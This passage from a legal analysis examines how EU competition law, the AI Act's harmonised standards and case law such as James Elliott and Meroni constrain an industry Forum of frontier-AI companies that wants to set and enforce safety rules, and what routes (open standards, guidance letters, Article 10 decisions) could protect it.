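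The standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS noted that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus. Partly because of the delays, the European Parliament and Council postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

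This work concerns high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, not the general-purpose models that the Forum deals with. Article 40 of the Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and the code is meant to help providers until those standards exist. The Forum's members could therefore propose one of their evaluation methods as the basis for a future European standard.

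### Whether privately written standards are public measures

The Court of Justice examined the legal status of harmonised standards in *James Elliott* in 2016. An Irish builder had sued its supplier over crushed stone used in a Dublin youth centre. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, which cracked the floors and ceilings. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret CEN's European standard for the stone.

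The Court said it could, because the standard formed part of EU law. A private body had drafted it, but the Commission had "initiated, managed and monitored" the process, EU legislation had set the essential requirements, and the standard had gained legal effect only when the Commission published a reference to it. The standard still did not bind the Irish courts in deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract.

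*James Elliott* was not a competition case, and the Court did not decide whether Article 101 applies to the people who write a standard. But the Court relied on features similar to those it had looked for in the Italian road haulage case. In its request, the Commission sets out what the standard must achieve, and it can refuse to list a standard that falls short. If no suitable standard appears, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead, much as the German transport minister could set a tariff himself. There is therefore a good argument that a listed AI standard is a public measure.

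The argument is weaker on the drafters' independence and the precision of their instructions. A standard for crushed stone can specify how much sulphur the stone may contain, whereas the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The experts who must decide what that means for software that ranks job applicants may work for companies that sell it.

The membership of the AI committee has attracted criticism. A complaint to the European Ombudsman followed discussions with the Commission about the range of experts on the committee and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness would strengthen the case that the standards serve the public and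 not just the companies that help write them.

Competition law can still apply to what happens in a standards committee when public authorities are involved. The Swedish company EMC Development complained that cement producers had used a European standard to keep its new type of cement off the market. The Commission considered the complaint under the competition rules and rejected it, and the General Court upheld that decision in 2010. The Commission had relied on the openness of the procedure, not on any immunity for European standards. If experts from two AI companies privately agreed to keep a rival's testing method out of a standard, the Commission's later approval of the standard would not excuse their agreement.

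The general-purpose code is under closer public control than the standards, since the AI Office organised the drafting and independent experts wrote the text. But under *ROGON*, a body without powers typical of a public authority needs an express regulatory power, and Article 56 does not give one to the companies that sign a code or the associations that comment on it.

### How much power the Commission could hand over

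A future law might try to give the Forum such a power, but *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment, limits what EU institutions can delegate. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had delegated the running of a scrap-metal scheme to two bodies set up under Belgian private law, which charged steelmakers a levy to even out the cost of imported and domestic scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a decision ordering it to pay.

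The Court annulled the decision. It accepted that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria. But an institution may not delegate a wide discretion that lets a private body make economic policy, because responsibility would then pass to people who do not answer for it under the Treaty. The High Authority could refuse to approve the bodies' decisions, but the Court did not consider this enough. It added that the institution must make any delegation expressly.

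Under *Meroni*, the Commission might be allowed to have the Forum run a specified test on new models and report the scores, with clear instructions and proper review. But it could not let the Forum decide how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to withhold it. That decision involves weighing public safety against the model's benefits and the developer's interests, and under *Meroni*, only public institutions may exercise that kind of discretion.

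Harmonised standards may also be hard to reconcile with *Meroni*, because deciding what level of accuracy is appropriate involves discretion. The Advocate General in *James Elliott* described the system as a controlled delegation to a private body and thought the Commission's supervision was sufficient. The Court did not discuss *Meroni*. Even the Advocate General's view gives little support to an association that sets its own rules, because it depends on the Commission's supervision.

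The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose models. A Member State such as France might give a professional body power to regulate lawyers or accountants, but it would have little room to make the Forum the regulator of frontier models.

The AI Act does delegate work to private bodies. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office is responsible for testing certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. The Commission must entrust this testing to notified bodies, which are organisations designated by public authorities to check whether products comply with the law. They act on the Commission's behalf, and it can withdraw the task immediately if they do it badly. Notified bodies must be independent of the companies whose systems they assess, so the Forum could not test its members' systems while they controlled its board. An independent testing organisation would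 be a much better candidate, though the procedure applies to AI systems, not to general-purpose models as such.

### Taking part in an official process and acting alone

Suppose the Forum develops a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and sends it to the AI Office. If the office organises a revision of the code and the independent experts include the test, a company that uses it is following a text that public authorities have assessed. If the Forum instead tells its members not to release a model until the model passes the test, the Forum has made the rule, and no public authority has decided that companies should wait, even though the test may be identical.

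An official might praise the Forum's rule in a speech, or the Commission might find that a code drafted by industry covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Such an endorsement would be useful evidence that the rule has a legitimate aim and is suitable for achieving it, and much better evidence than an official's silence, but it would not amount to a public mandate. The assessment under Article 56 concerns whether a code covers the duties in the Act, so a clause that went beyond those duties and prevented members from supplying certain competitors would still need its own justification.

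A Forum member that complies with the code because it has signed it is in a strong position. Its position would be weaker if it cited the code to defend a stricter rule agreed with its rivals, because the code lets each signatory do more on its own.

The AI Act can also make private enforcement harder to justify. In the cases on nail guns and Slovak banks, the Court expected firms to take their concerns to public authorities, and the Commission can now act on concerns about frontier models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had, how these affected the EU and what they changed afterwards. The Commission can then evaluate models, impose fines or remove a model from the market. If the Forum's cloud companies agreed to cut off a developer they considered dangerous, a court would ask why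 they had not first reported the developer to the Commission's AI Office.

The Forum would have a reasonable answer if the office lacked the means to check. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society organisations argue that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. Until it does, an agreement among the Forum's members to let outside experts check their safety claims would provide a check that public enforcement does not. This would help show that the agreement was necessary, at least as long as it applied only to the members.

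### What the Forum can do without the exception

The simplest way for the Forum to stay within the law is to set standards that do not restrict competition. The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors. They treat a standard as normally outside the prohibition if it meets four conditions:

- All competitors in the markets affected can take part in setting the standard.
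- The procedure is transparent.
- Nobody has to comply with the standard.
- Everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The Forum's published guidance meets the last two conditions fairly easily, because anyone can read it and nobody appears to be bound by it. The first is harder to meet, because only companies that develop or deploy frontier models can join. The Forum could publish drafts early and consider comments from outsiders, which the Guidelines accept as a way to lessen the harm from restricted participation. A small AI company could then explain, for example, that it could not afford a proposed test.

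An association that pressures others to reject products that do not meet its standard runs a much greater legal risk. The Guidelines give this as an example of a restriction by object. They do not bind the courts, but the example closely resembles a joint refusal to rent computers to developers whose models have not passed the Forum's evaluation.

The Guidelines are more flexible about sustainability standards. Companies that adopt one may bind themselves to follow it, provided they do not force it on others and remain free to go further. Among other conditions, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined share of any affected market must not exceed 20%. The Guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include respect for human rights, but AI safety is not among their examples. The Forum could argue that the definition also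 covers a rule against releasing models that help people make weapons, but it would be unwise to rely on this without asking the Commission.

An industry body could ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter, which gives the Commission's view of a planned agreement. A 2022 notice made these letters available for "novel and unresolved" questions, according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector*. The Commission issued the first two on 9 July 2025. One concerned port operators that wanted to cut carbon emissions by switching to battery-electric container-handling equipment. The other concerned car companies that wanted to negotiate patent licences together. BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Thyssenkrupp and Volkswagen had asked for that letter in December 2024, about seven months earlier, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission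 clarifies rules for “licencing negotiation groups”*. The Commission does not appear to have issued any more letters since.

Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* points out that both schemes were open and voluntary. The law firm Steptoe sees the letters as a sign that the Commission wants to help companies whose plans support EU policy goals. An AI safety agreement could fit that description, and whether a trade association may use the public-interest exception is unresolved. The Standards Authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would be a suitable subject for a letter if they asked about definite rules and not a general idea. A favourable letter would largely protect them from Commission fines if they relied on it in good faith, but national courts and authorities could still disagree with it.

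The Commission can provide more certainty under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, the main regulation on enforcing the competition rules. If the EU's public interest requires it, the Commission can formally decide that Article 101 does not prohibit an agreement, either because it falls outside Article 101(1) or because it meets the conditions for exemption under Article 101(3). National courts may not contradict such a decision. In principle, the Commission could base such a decision on the public-interest exception.

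Companies cannot apply for a decision under Article 10, because the Commission acts only on its own initiative. The regulation reserves these decisions for exceptional cases, particularly new kinds of agreement that earlier cases have not settled. A common safety standard for frontier models could qualify, but as of its 2024 evaluation of the regulation, the Commission had never used the power.
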